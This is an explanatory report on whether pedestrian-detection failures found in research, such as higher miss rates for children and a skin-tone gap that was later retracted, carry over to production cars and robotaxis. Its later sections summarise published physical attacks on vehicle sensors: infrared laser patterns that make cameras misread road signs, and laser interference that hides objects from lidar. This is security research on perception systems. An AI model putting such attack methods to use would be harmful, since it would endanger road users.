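# Do perception failures found in research recur in production vehicles?

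## What has to hold for a laboratory failure to recur in a production vehicle?

Most new cars can brake for pedestrians automatically, and robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. Both depend on a perception system, the sensors and software that work out what is around a vehicle and where. Researchers have found that such software misses some people more often than others, misreads altered road signs and gets worse in darkness and glare. They found most of these failures by running publicly available software on recorded images or in simulators. Production vehicles, meaning those sold to the public or carrying passengers in commercial service, use their makers' own sensors and software, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

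A failure found in research transfers to a production vehicle if it recurs there for the same reason. A car that hits a pedestrian because mud covers its camera has not reproduced a flaw in a published neural network, even if the two events look alike.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a man in a dark coat is crossing an unlit road at night, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. His coat reflects a little of the headlight beam into a camera behind the windscreen. The camera records perhaps twenty frames a second, each a grid of pixels. In each frame, an object detector, usually a neural network, draws boxes around whatever resembles the things it learned to find in training. It gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The man's box is labelled "pedestrian", with a score of 0.42.

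Whether he counts as detected now depends on the confidence threshold, a number that engineers chose in advance. The software discards his box at a threshold of 0.5 and keeps it at 0.4. The lower threshold would also keep a signpost that scored 0.45, and the car might then brake for it. The miss rate, the share of objects present that a detector fails to report, therefore depends on the threshold, and two studies of the same network can correctly report different figures. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three public detection pipelines at a common threshold of 0.1 and warn that this setting strikes a different balance between misses and false detections in each. Their scoring rule allows a box to be up to 2 metres from the object's true centre, so a car reported 2.1 metres out of place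 counts as missed, although a real vehicle could probably cope with the error.

The software may still register a pedestrian after the detector discards the box around him. Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or other sensors into one account of the scene, and a radar echo from the right spot may keep the pedestrian in that account. Tracking links detections over time, so the software keeps a pedestrian on its list through a few frames in which he isn't detected. The planner receives the resulting list of objects, with their positions and likely paths, and decides whether to continue, slow down or stop. If it decides to slow down or stop, the control software sets the brake pressure.

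Some vehicles use an end-to-end network, a single model that goes from sensor data to driving decisions, instead of separate stages. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on driving AI, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) described these networks as suitable only for demonstrations. But two years later, in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) reported that end-to-end methods were becoming predominant in planning. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that many recent end-to-end networks still produce detections and tracks along the way. Developers train all the stages of these networks together, however, so it is harder to tell where a perception error ends and a planning error begins.

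### Who else can brake

The consequences of a missed detection depend on whether a human is also driving. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated limits, such as a mapped part of a city.

The engineering body SAE International draws a similar line in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where avoiding crashes is part of the system's function. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the taxonomy because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role.

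If emergency braking misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the driver is still driving, so a collision happens only if the driver fails too. The two failures are not independent, because people also struggle to see a dark coat on an unlit road. The driver is therefore least reliable in some of the same places as the camera. A robotaxi has no driver on board as a backup. At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it, and a pedestrian the system has not detected will not trigger that request.

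Pedestrian automatic emergency braking matters here because so many cars have it. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in December 2026, reported that manufacturers had met a pledge to fit emergency braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, and that current systems can typically detect pedestrians. A week earlier, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had proposed to postpone its stricter performance rule from 2029 to 2031 for major manufacturers. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. If the system detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes hard for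 no reason. A manufacturer that wants to avoid this will set a higher confidence threshold for detection and accept that the system will miss some real pedestrians.

### How researchers usually test

Researchers typically take a detector whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. They run it on a public dataset such as nuScenes, which holds 1,000 recorded driving scenes with the objects marked twice a second, and compare the detector's boxes with the marked objects frame by frame. No vehicle responds to the boxes, so the study produces a component-level result, which measures one part alone, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian. A system-level result measures what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it stops, and comes from a real vehicle or a simulator that runs the complete driving software.

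Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, most of them from 2017 to 2021, on attacks against driving AI and defences against them. In 74.6% of the works, the researchers tested only components. For camera object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4% included a system-level test. This is partly because system-level tests are expensive and deliberately provoking crashes is dangerous. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at $250,000, not including the cost of a track.

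A per-frame score weighs all errors alike. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score exactly as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres away on a collision course. Detection scores still partly reflect danger. In simulated driving, Liao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between collision rate and mean average precision, a standard detection score. The correlation rose to 0.93 for a score of their own that also penalises boxes placed farther away than the real object, or too small to cover it. The usefulness of a laboratory ranking of detectors to a car buyer therefore depends on the score used, and mean average precision is not the best one available.

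Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, take two sample claims from an earlier template for arguing that a vehicle is safe. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. Nothing in the template connects the detection rate to the crash rate.

### The conditions for transfer

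Safety engineers already have terms for the connection between laboratory failures and production failures. ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle hazards that arise without anything being broken, covers "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, an insufficiency may produce hazardous behaviour only under a specific circumstance, called the triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies this idea to detectors, where the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

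For a laboratory failure to cause crashes on the road in the same way, the following must all hold:

1. The same stimulus reaches the production vehicle's sensor.
2. The production detector makes the same kind of error.
3. The error survives sensor fusion and tracking.
4. The vehicle acts wrongly because of it.
5. The situation arises on real roads.

A university team might find that a public detector misses the man in the dark coat in 70 of 100 recorded night frames. That result may depend on the camera's lens, exposure setting and mounting height, and on the test car's headlights. A production car with better headlights may record a brighter image of him, so its detector may not miss him as often. Deliberate attacks that work in research may also fail on production vehicles. Shen and colleagues stress that changing pixels in an image file is different from changing a physical object so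 that a camera records those pixels.

Even if the production camera delivers an equally murky image, the manufacturer's network may still detect the man in the dark coat. It was trained on different data, possibly including many dark coats, and it uses a threshold that the university team does not know. A triggering condition exposes a particular weakness, so a scene that causes one detector to fail may not affect another.

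The misses also have to occur in a harmful pattern. If a detector misses a person in seventy of a hundred frames but the misses are scattered, the thirty detections may be enough to keep tracking him. If the seventy misses are consecutive, at twenty frames a second, he goes undetected for three and a half seconds. The average miss rate is the same in both cases. Salay and colleagues therefore define dangerous errors as patterns over a stretch of driving. One of their examples is a drive in which at least 30% of the moments contain a missed object within 20 metres.

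Then there is the question of whether the vehicle does anything wrong. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard a car must brake to avoid an object. For an object that is not moving along the road, the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *v t*)),

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object when the car detects it and *t* the delay before the brakes act, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car that detects the man at 40 metres needs about 2.7 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the detector misses him for the next second or so and finds him at 25 metres, the figure is 4.6, which is hard but possible. At 15 metres it is 8.9, close to the limit of about 10 that they assume for emergency braking. The same one-second lapse is thus harmless or disastrous depending on when it occurs.

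Most perception errors seem to be harmless. Across two public datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their chosen severity thresholds. The figure covers only cars and trucks, not pedestrians, who are smaller and change direction more easily. It may also understate the harmless share, because the filter for possible collisions was deliberately loose. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. The harmless share also varies between vehicles. *PEM* (2023), a paper on modelling perception errors for virtual tests, notes that some driving styles require better perception than others. A cautious planner that slows down on every unlit road can tolerate misses that a faster one could not.

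Recurrence also depends on exposure. Salay and colleagues split the risk of a crash into how often the hazardous situation occurs, how often the dangerous pattern of errors occurs within it, and how often a crash follows. As an invented example, suppose a car meets a dark-coated pedestrian in its path on an unlit road once every 10,000 kilometres. Its detector misses the pedestrian for long enough to be dangerous in one encounter out of 200, and half of those encounters end in a collision. That makes one collision every 4 million kilometres. Few drivers would ever experience one, but a fleet covering 4 billion kilometres a year would have about 1,000 a year.

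### What a single study can establish

Hardly any study tests every step from the laboratory failure to the production vehicle's response. A study that compares a public detector's miss rates by pedestrians' age and skin tone shows an error in that detector, but doesn't test any of the conditions about the production vehicle. Driving a production car past an altered road sign shows how that car responded, but may not show why.

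Fernández Llorca and colleagues rank security findings by how close they come to the road. The lowest level is a flaw in an algorithm doing an unrelated task, followed by a flaw in a relevant driving task, a demonstration in a vehicle or testbed, and a reported problem in a vehicle in ordinary traffic. They add that a problem can appear on the road without anyone having seen it in a laboratory first. A finding higher on the scale is stronger evidence that something goes wrong, but not necessarily better evidence about the cause. If a production car strikes a dark-coated dummy on a test track, the detector may have missed the dummy, tracking may have dropped it, or the braking function may not operate at that speed. Outsiders often cannot tell which, because the software is proprietary. Stopping for the dummy doesn't establish that the car would stop for a real pedestrian either, since the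 maker could have tuned the system to standard targets. Fernández Llorca and colleagues raise this concern about pedestrians whose clothing and appearance differ from the dummy's.

### Errors, behaviour and harm

The claim that a research finding "applies to real cars" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the production detector has the same error pattern as the public one, for example that it misses people in dark coats more often than people in light ones. It may mean that these errors also make the car brake late for people in dark coats or not at all. Or it may mean that the errors lead to harm, so that cars with this system injure more people in dark coats than they would if the detector detected people equally well whatever their coat colour.

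Each of these claims is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) similarly separates a vehicle's hazardous behaviour from the hazard, which arises only when that behaviour combines with the surrounding traffic or environment. For example, the car may brake late for the man but miss him because he heard it and stepped back.

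Reasoning in the other direction, from injuries to a faulty detector, is no safer. People in dark clothing would probably be over-represented among pedestrians struck at night even if no car had a camera, because human drivers also struggle to see them. Cars with emergency braking would show an excess of such injuries if the detector were biased, but also if it were unbiased and prevented the same fraction of collisions regardless of clothing. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a comparison with similar cars that lack the system, or access to the detector's output from the seconds before impact.

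## Do research findings on children and skin tone apply to cars on the road?

In August 2023, news sites reported that driverless cars were worse at detecting children and people with dark skin. Their source was a study in which researchers ran eight public detectors on stored street photographs, with no cars involved. Later versions of the paper still report the finding about children but not the one about skin tone.

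### What the researchers measured

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues compared four general object detectors, which also find things like cars and traffic lights, with four that specialise in pedestrians. They presented the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel*, in June 2025. The 8,311 images were taken by vehicle-mounted cameras and came from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, an American collection.

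Two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. This produced 20,115 age labels, only 591 of them for children.

Only BDD100K had skin-tone labels, 2,724 for light skin and 789 for dark. These counts exactly match the training-set labels in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). That study included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, for example 50 wide by 200 tall. The skin-tone comparison is therefore about people close to the camera, while the age comparison includes many people who appear smaller in the image.

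A pedestrian counted as detected if the detector's box and the true box shared more than half of the total area they covered together. Li and colleagues subtracted one group's miss rate from the other's and used a two-proportion z-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. They called the difference significant if that probability was below 5%.

These are the miss rates in the later versions, in per cent. The first four detectors are the general ones.

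| Detector | Children | Adults | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 42.47 | 12.64 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| RetinaNet | 44.33 | 14.36 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.06 | 5.24 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 26.57 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet | 53.47 | 36.62 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP | 50.42 | 37.74 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
| MGAN | 46.53 | 33.58 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet | 61.25 | 44.69 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
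| Average | 43.89 | 23.75 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

### The gap for children

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The average miss rate was 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults, or 1.85 times as high for children. The difference of "20.14%" given in the abstract is therefore in percentage points.

A detector can miss many children even if the gap between its miss rates for children and adults is small. CSP has the smallest gap, 12.68 percentage points, but misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a gap of 20.82 points but misses only about a quarter of them, so a carmaker choosing between the two to protect children should choose Faster R-CNN.

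The overall gap of 20.14 points between the miss rates for children and adults probably understates the gap under equal lighting. The gap was 22.45 points in daytime images and 25.48 at night. The miss rates imply that about 26% of the labelled adults were in night images, compared with 12% of the children. Detectors miss more people of any age at night, so this difference raises the overall miss rate for adults more than for children. The night miss rate for children, 63.20%, is based on only about 70 children.

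The finding looks solid. Li and colleagues compared children with adults separately for each detector on each dataset, and 30 of the 32 comparisons showed a significant gap. Chance alone would produce one or two. The gap persisted when they randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults, so the shortage of children in the test images doesn't explain it. It could still come from a shortage of children in the images used to train the detectors.

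Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children's bounding boxes tend to be smaller than adults', and the pedestrians that the detectors missed also tend to have smaller boxes. This suggests that size contributes to the gap, but doesn't show that it explains all of it. Comparing children with adults who take up the same number of pixels would be a better check. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) did something similar for posture by repeating their analysis on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall.

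Whether the detection gap between children and adults recurs in production vehicles depends on its cause. A child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance in any camera, so a gap due to size should recur to some extent, depending on the vehicle's cameras. A gap due to a lack of children in the training images would recur only if the carmaker's images had the same lack. One reason to suspect size is that earlier work by Brandao, described in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024), also found a higher miss rate for children in older detectors that did not use deep learning.

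### How the skin-tone gap disappeared

The preprint now called *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) went online on 5 August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. It reported average miss rates of 38.58% for dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% for light-skinned ones, a gap of 7.52 points. King's College London, the university of co-author Jie Zhang, issued a press release titled *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). It gave the gap as just over 7.5% and added that poor light made it significantly worse. Gizmodo's *Driverless Cars Are Worse at Spotting Kids and Dark-Skinned People, Study Says* repeated both claims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI harms. Its entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), classed the study as an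 "AI Incident", as if the detectors had already endangered people on a road.

In the later versions, the detectors miss 29.71% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 30.15% of light-skinned ones, a 0.44-point difference in the opposite direction from before. The difference at night is also reversed, with the detectors missing 47.17% of light-skinned people and 44.01% of dark-skinned people. The revision was not thorough, since the introduction to *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still says that detectors show significant bias across skin-tone groups, just before it reports the 0.44-point gap.

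The old figure kept circulating after the revision. In May 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper looked for the source of a claim in The Atlantic that autonomous vehicles are less able to detect people of color. In The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist*, she traces it to an unsourced statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was probably based on the 2023 preprint.

The reason the number changed is unclear. Piper guesses that the researchers adopted a better image configuration, which made the problem go away. The numbers don't fit this explanation especially well. Between the versions, the miss rate fell by almost nine points for dark-skinned people but by less than one for light-skinned people, and a generally better setup should have helped both groups. Perhaps this one happened to help only one group, or perhaps something else changed too, such as the labels or the choice of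 images.

Settings can greatly change such figures. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0 to 0.75, ALFNet's overall miss rate on their images rose from 7% to 61%. A skin-tone gap that disappears between two versions of the same experiment is weak evidence about software the researchers didn't test.

The new average of 0.44 is close to zero partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. All four general detectors miss light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while ALFNet, CSP and MGAN miss dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Because a car has its own detector, the small average across all eight gives a carmaker little reassurance.

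### What the 2019 study found

The revised result fits the earlier evidence better than the original did. Wilson and colleagues tested eight variants of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, on BDD100K images that showed 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, and counted types 1 to 3 as light and 4 to 6 as dark. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector misses fewer people and makes fewer false detections.

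When a box had to overlap the true one by 75%, the detectors averaged 67.1% for light-skinned people and 55.9% for dark-skinned people. At 50% overlap, the threshold Li and colleagues used, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. Inaccurate boxes may still matter on the road, as Liao and colleagues' simulations suggested.

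Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They calculated that their score for dark-skinned people could be off by as much as 17 points, more than the 11-point gap they found. Confirming a five-point gap would have required about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people, more than they knew of in any academic driving dataset. But they found the gap in every variant they tried, and it remained when they excluded partly hidden people.

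Darkness didn't explain the skin-tone gap. One detector scored higher for dark-skinned people at night, although there were only 15 of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but the 2.8 points are the same detector's gap across all hours.

### Do carmakers inherit the bias?

Zhang argued in the King's College London press release that carmakers usually build their pedestrian-detection software on the same open-source systems her team tested, so "we can be quite sure that they are running into the same issues".

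Open-source systems provide an architecture, the layout of a neural network, and often trained weights. A carmaker can keep the architecture and train new weights on its own images, which may change the skin-tone gap. Wilson and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on BDD100K and compared it with one of the same architecture trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. At 75% overlap, the gap was 9.5 points for the COCO version and 6.3 for the BDD100K version.

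They also changed how much each group counted in training. When errors on dark-skinned people counted three times as much, the score for that group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%, close to the 59.8% for light-skinned people before the change. The architecture stayed the same, so a carmaker that uses a public architecture could have a larger or smaller gap than the public detector.

Zhang's argument has another problem when applied to skin tone, because it relied on the 7.5% figure. In the revised results, the public detectors differ in which group they miss more often, so there is no common bias for carmakers to inherit. The argument is much stronger when applied to children. All eight detectors miss children more often than adults despite differences in design, and a possible cause is children's smaller size, which new training data may not overcome. But the gap ranges from 13 to 30 points among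 the public detectors, so nobody can use it to predict the gap for a particular car.

Piper goes too far in the other direction when she concludes that modern vision software shows no racial disparities. Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a detector built on a newer architecture called a transformer, on labelled photographs and in a driving simulator. A simulator can change a pedestrian's skin tone or body size while holding constant the clothing, distance and background, which vary between photographs of different people. They found that both characteristics affected detection, depending on the mix of people in the scene. Simulated bodies only roughly resemble real ones, but the result is enough to keep the question open.

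Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found that face detectors missed Black people's faces notably more often than others. Leaving Black people out of the training images widened the gap more than leaving out any other group. Pedestrian detectors work mostly from clothing and body shape, so their errors may differ, but the main question for a carmaker is still what images it used for training.

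### Do lidar and radar remove the gap?

Gizmodo asked several companies about the study. Cruise and Tesla did not respond. Sandy Karp, a spokesperson for the robotaxi company Waymo, said that its vehicles detect pedestrians with lidar and radar as well as cameras, and that the company works to make its training data representative.

This is a fair criticism of the study's scope. Li and colleagues tested only camera images, and Waymo's vehicles have other sensors that could detect someone the camera software misses. Piper argues that skin tone doesn't affect lidar or radar, though children are still smaller targets for them. That is plausible, but she gives no measurements, and Waymo gave none in its reply. The reply also doesn't apply to camera-only cars, such as Teslas.

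Extra sensors don't guarantee equal performance either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera misses 10% of adults and 25% of children, and a lidar misses 10% of adults and 20% of children. If the two fail independently and either can detect a person alone, the vehicle misses 1% of adults and 5% of children. It misses both groups far less often than the camera alone would, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 4. But it misses children five times as often as adults, up from two and a half times. Real sensors don't fail independently, and Pathiraja and colleagues note that cameras play a critical role even in vehicles with lidar.

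Training a detector on representative data would not ensure that it detects children as well as adults, either. Children made up about 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled. If a training set has the same proportion and weights each person equally, the detector's errors on adults will dominate what it learns. Wilson and colleagues make the same point about dark-skinned people, who were outnumbered by light-skinned people about three and a half to one in the data they studied.

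Waymo could answer the question by publishing how often its complete perception system misses children and adults at the same distances. There could be a large difference between groups even with the low overall rate of pedestrian injuries that Piper cites in the company's favour.

Searches turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 in which outside researchers compared lidar or fused detection across age or skin-tone groups. They also turned up no test of a production vehicle that varied a pedestrian's skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study is much larger than its predecessors, with 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, but it covers only cameras and posture. Its eight detectors tended to miss people more when they had their legs together or their arms straight, or when the camera saw them from the side. The last is worrying because people crossing a road are usually side-on to approaching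 cars.

### Why the dummy tests can't isolate body size

IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, tests pedestrian automatic emergency braking in production cars with an adult dummy and a child dummy. The two tests differ in more than the size of the dummy, so a difference in results may not be due to size alone.

According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the child dummy runs into the road from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while the adult dummy walks across in the dark. The car approaches at 12 and 25 mph in both tests and earns points for how much it slows down. A car may do worse with the child because of the parked vehicles, or better because of the daylight.

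Parked vehicles can make it much harder to stop in time by hiding the dummy until late. With the same 0.3-second braking delay as in the earlier calculation, a car travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) needs to brake at about 2 m/s² if the dummy comes into view three seconds before impact, but at about 8 m/s² if it comes into view one second before. The car would still need to brake harder in the second case even if its detector recognised children and adults equally well. David Aylor of IIHS told Engineer Live that the child test was the toughest because the dummy was hidden.

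Older results don't isolate the effect of body size either. Before 2024, IIHS also ran the adult tests in daylight, which removes the difference in lighting, but the adult walked in full view while the child ran out from behind parked cars. IIHS (2022) described an experiment that put nine vehicles through the child and adult scenarios in the dark, but the child again came from behind parked cars. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* is a larger analysis, covering 5,894 trials with 212 vehicles, but none of the trials used a child dummy. A test of body size would have to change the dummy while keeping its path, speed, visibility and lighting the same.

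Real collisions can be ambiguous in the same way. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) disclosed that one of its vehicles had hit a young pedestrian in Santa Monica that January, and Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported that she had come out from behind a car.

Buyers also can't learn from the regular ratings how well a car brakes for a child in the dark, the condition in which the public detectors in Li and colleagues' study did worst, missing almost two children in three. IIHS omitted the child scenario when it introduced its night test because few child pedestrian deaths happen at night, according to its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. That choice makes sense if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible.

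## How do cameras, radar and lidar change which failures carry over?

A failure that starts in one kind of sensor can recur only in a vehicle with a similar sensor, and even then another sensor may make up for it. Many driving studies use the nuScenes recordings, which come from cars with six cameras, five radars and one 32-line lidar. Eastland (2026) reports in *特斯拉被困纯视觉* ("Tesla trapped in pure vision"), a Chinese commentary, that Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while Tesla's has eight cameras and no lidar or radar.

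### What a camera records

A camera is a passive sensor, meaning it depends on light from elsewhere. The lens sets the field of view, the angle the camera covers. A wider field of view spreads the same pixels over more of the scene, leaving fewer for each pedestrian.

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a camera can record in one image. The contrast between oncoming headlights and a dark road can exceed it. If the camera shortens its exposure to reduce the glare, a man in a dark coat beside the headlights may look as black as the road behind him, and no detector can find him in that image. Many car cameras combine several exposures to reduce this problem.

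The camera's electronics then turn the raw readings into a picture by filling in colours, suppressing noise, brightening shadows and often shrinking the result. Noise suppression can smooth away the faint outline of a coat. The stored images that researchers download have already been processed, perhaps differently from how a production car would process them.

Low contrast is a problem for any camera. When Tesla extended its evening robotaxi service in Austin from 10 to 11 pm in October 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the main thing left to solve was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". The service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Musk's remark suggests that a known weakness of public detectors also limits a production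 system, though he gave no miss rates and Tesla may have other reasons for its hours.

### How far away is a child 50 pixels tall?

Detectors have no sharp limit at 50 pixels, the minimum height in Li and colleagues' study, but it is a convenient height for comparing cameras. A person's height in the image is

*h* = *f H* / *d*,

where *H* is the person's real height, *d* the distance and *f* the camera's focal length in pixels. For a simple lens, *f* is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle.

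A camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree view has a focal length of about 1,109 pixels, so a child 1.1 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall at 24 metres. With an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 30-degree view, the focal length is about 7,166 pixels, and the same child appears 50 pixels tall at 158 metres. That is about six and a half times as far, with a factor of three from the extra pixels and a little more than two from the narrower view.

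With the 0.3-second braking delay used earlier and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 42 metres from 80 km/h and 63 metres from 100 km/h. If its detector did need 50 pixels, a car with the first camera could see the child in time to stop from about 59 km/h at most. An adult 1.75 metres tall fills 50 pixels at 39 metres, so the car could stop for the adult from about 77 km/h. Between those two speeds, it would stop for the adult but hit the child. With the second camera, it could stop for both, even from 100 km/h.

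Better hardware can therefore remove the part of the gap caused by too few pixels within stopping distance. At 24 metres, the second camera gives the child more than 300 pixels. The child is still 63% as tall as the adult in the image, but that difference matters less when both are large.

Extra pixels do not remove the other causes of the gap. A detector that misses children because it saw few of them in training may still miss them at 300 pixels, and no camera can record a child behind a parked van. The extra pixels are also lost if the software shrinks the 3,840-pixel image to 1,280 pixels to save computing time, which cuts the 158 metres to 53.

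A camera with a 30-degree field of view covers less than 3 metres on either side of its centre line at a distance of ten metres, so it may not record a child about to step off the kerb. A car therefore needs wide cameras too, and a child close to the car may appear only in those.

### What radar and lidar measure

Radar sends out radio waves. The delay of the echo gives the distance to an object, and the change in frequency, known as the Doppler effect, gives how fast the object is approaching or receding. Darkness and glare don't affect radio waves, and rain and fog affect them only slightly.

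Radar gives little information about shape. It returns few points and typically measures distance ahead better than position to the side, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. It might detect something 40 metres away without showing whether it is a man in the lane or a signpost beside the lane. Speed helps to separate moving things from still ones, but less so for someone crossing the road, because a man walking straight across gets closer to the car at almost the same rate as the signpost does.

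Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections, each of which becomes a point in a three-dimensional "point cloud". The pulses can be much stronger than sunlight, which lets some lidars detect objects more than 200 metres away in daylight (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*). Because lidar provides its own light, camera failures caused by a lack of light should not recur in it.

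A failure caused by small size could carry over to lidar. The Hesai XT32, a lidar from 2020, spreads 32 scan lines over 31 degrees, so neighbouring lines are about 1 degree apart, or 87 centimetres at 50 metres. At that distance, one or two lines hit the child and about two hit the adult. A lidar with 128 evenly spaced lines over 40 degrees would put about four on the child and six on the adult. As with cameras, better hardware gives the detector more data on both people but doesn't change the ratio between them.

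Weather affects lidar more than radar, because fog droplets and snowflakes scatter laser light. Strong reflections can also interfere with lidar. Road signs in the United States must have a coating that sends light back towards its source. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity*, a 2019 paper, points out that signs therefore return a much stronger lidar signal than their surroundings, which makes them easy to find. But a very strong return can spill into neighbouring points and obscure a person standing next to the sign.

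Thermal cameras record the heat that bodies give off, so a man in a dark coat may stand out against a cold road even without headlights. He stands out less on a warm evening, when the road is close to his temperature. Thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, and they can't sit behind the windscreen because glass blocks the radiation they measure.

### One missing filter

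Some failures depend on a single part, such as a camera's infrared filter. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the image sensors typical of self-driving vehicles respond to near-infrared light (780 to 1,000 nanometres), which people can't see. Cameras usually have a filter that blocks this light because it distorts colours, but some carmakers leave the filter out to improve detection at night.

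Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, projected infrared laser patterns onto road signs. A camera without an infrared filter records the reflection as a purple or orange patch, which can make the software misread the sign. They tested four such cameras with recognition models trained on research datasets of signs. Indoors, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. Outdoors, with a camera in a car moving at up to 13 km/h, the software misread the sign in at least 80.5% of the frames.

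The attacker needs a camera similar to the victim's and a way to query similar recognition software. Sato and colleagues doubt that the attack would work in strong sunshine without a more dangerous laser, and their site was too small to test higher speeds.

Whether this failure carries over to a production car depends mostly on whether its camera also lacks the filter. If the camera has one, most of the pattern never reaches the image sensor, so the detector's quality makes no difference. The researchers believed that the Tesla Model 3 had unfiltered cameras but noted that manufacturers seldom disclose such details. They did not test a production car's own recognition software.

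A later study, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), found success rates averaging over 90% in almost all the camera positions it covered. It predicts similar results with other sensors because their sensitivity to near-infrared light is very similar. This is a good reason to expect the failure in other unfiltered cameras, but a camera with an infrared filter would produce a different image even if its sensor were similar.

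Adding a filter would also block infrared light that might have helped the camera record the man in the dark coat.

### Old and new lidars

An attacker can also send laser pulses into a lidar, which may process them as reflections of its own pulses and calculate false distances. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In their lidar study, Sato and colleagues examined nine models from 2016 to 2021.

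Much of the earlier work assumed that an attacker can create a fake object of a chosen shape, which was realistic only for the VLP-16 lidar. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses. The XT32 instead appears to send pulses in pairs with a recognisable interval, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also prevent an attacker from drawing a precise shape.

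Hiding a real object is easier because the attacker only has to scramble the object's points. In the affected part of the scene, interference removed 78% of the points from the VLP-16 and 80% from the much newer Livox Horizon, but only 2% from the XT32.

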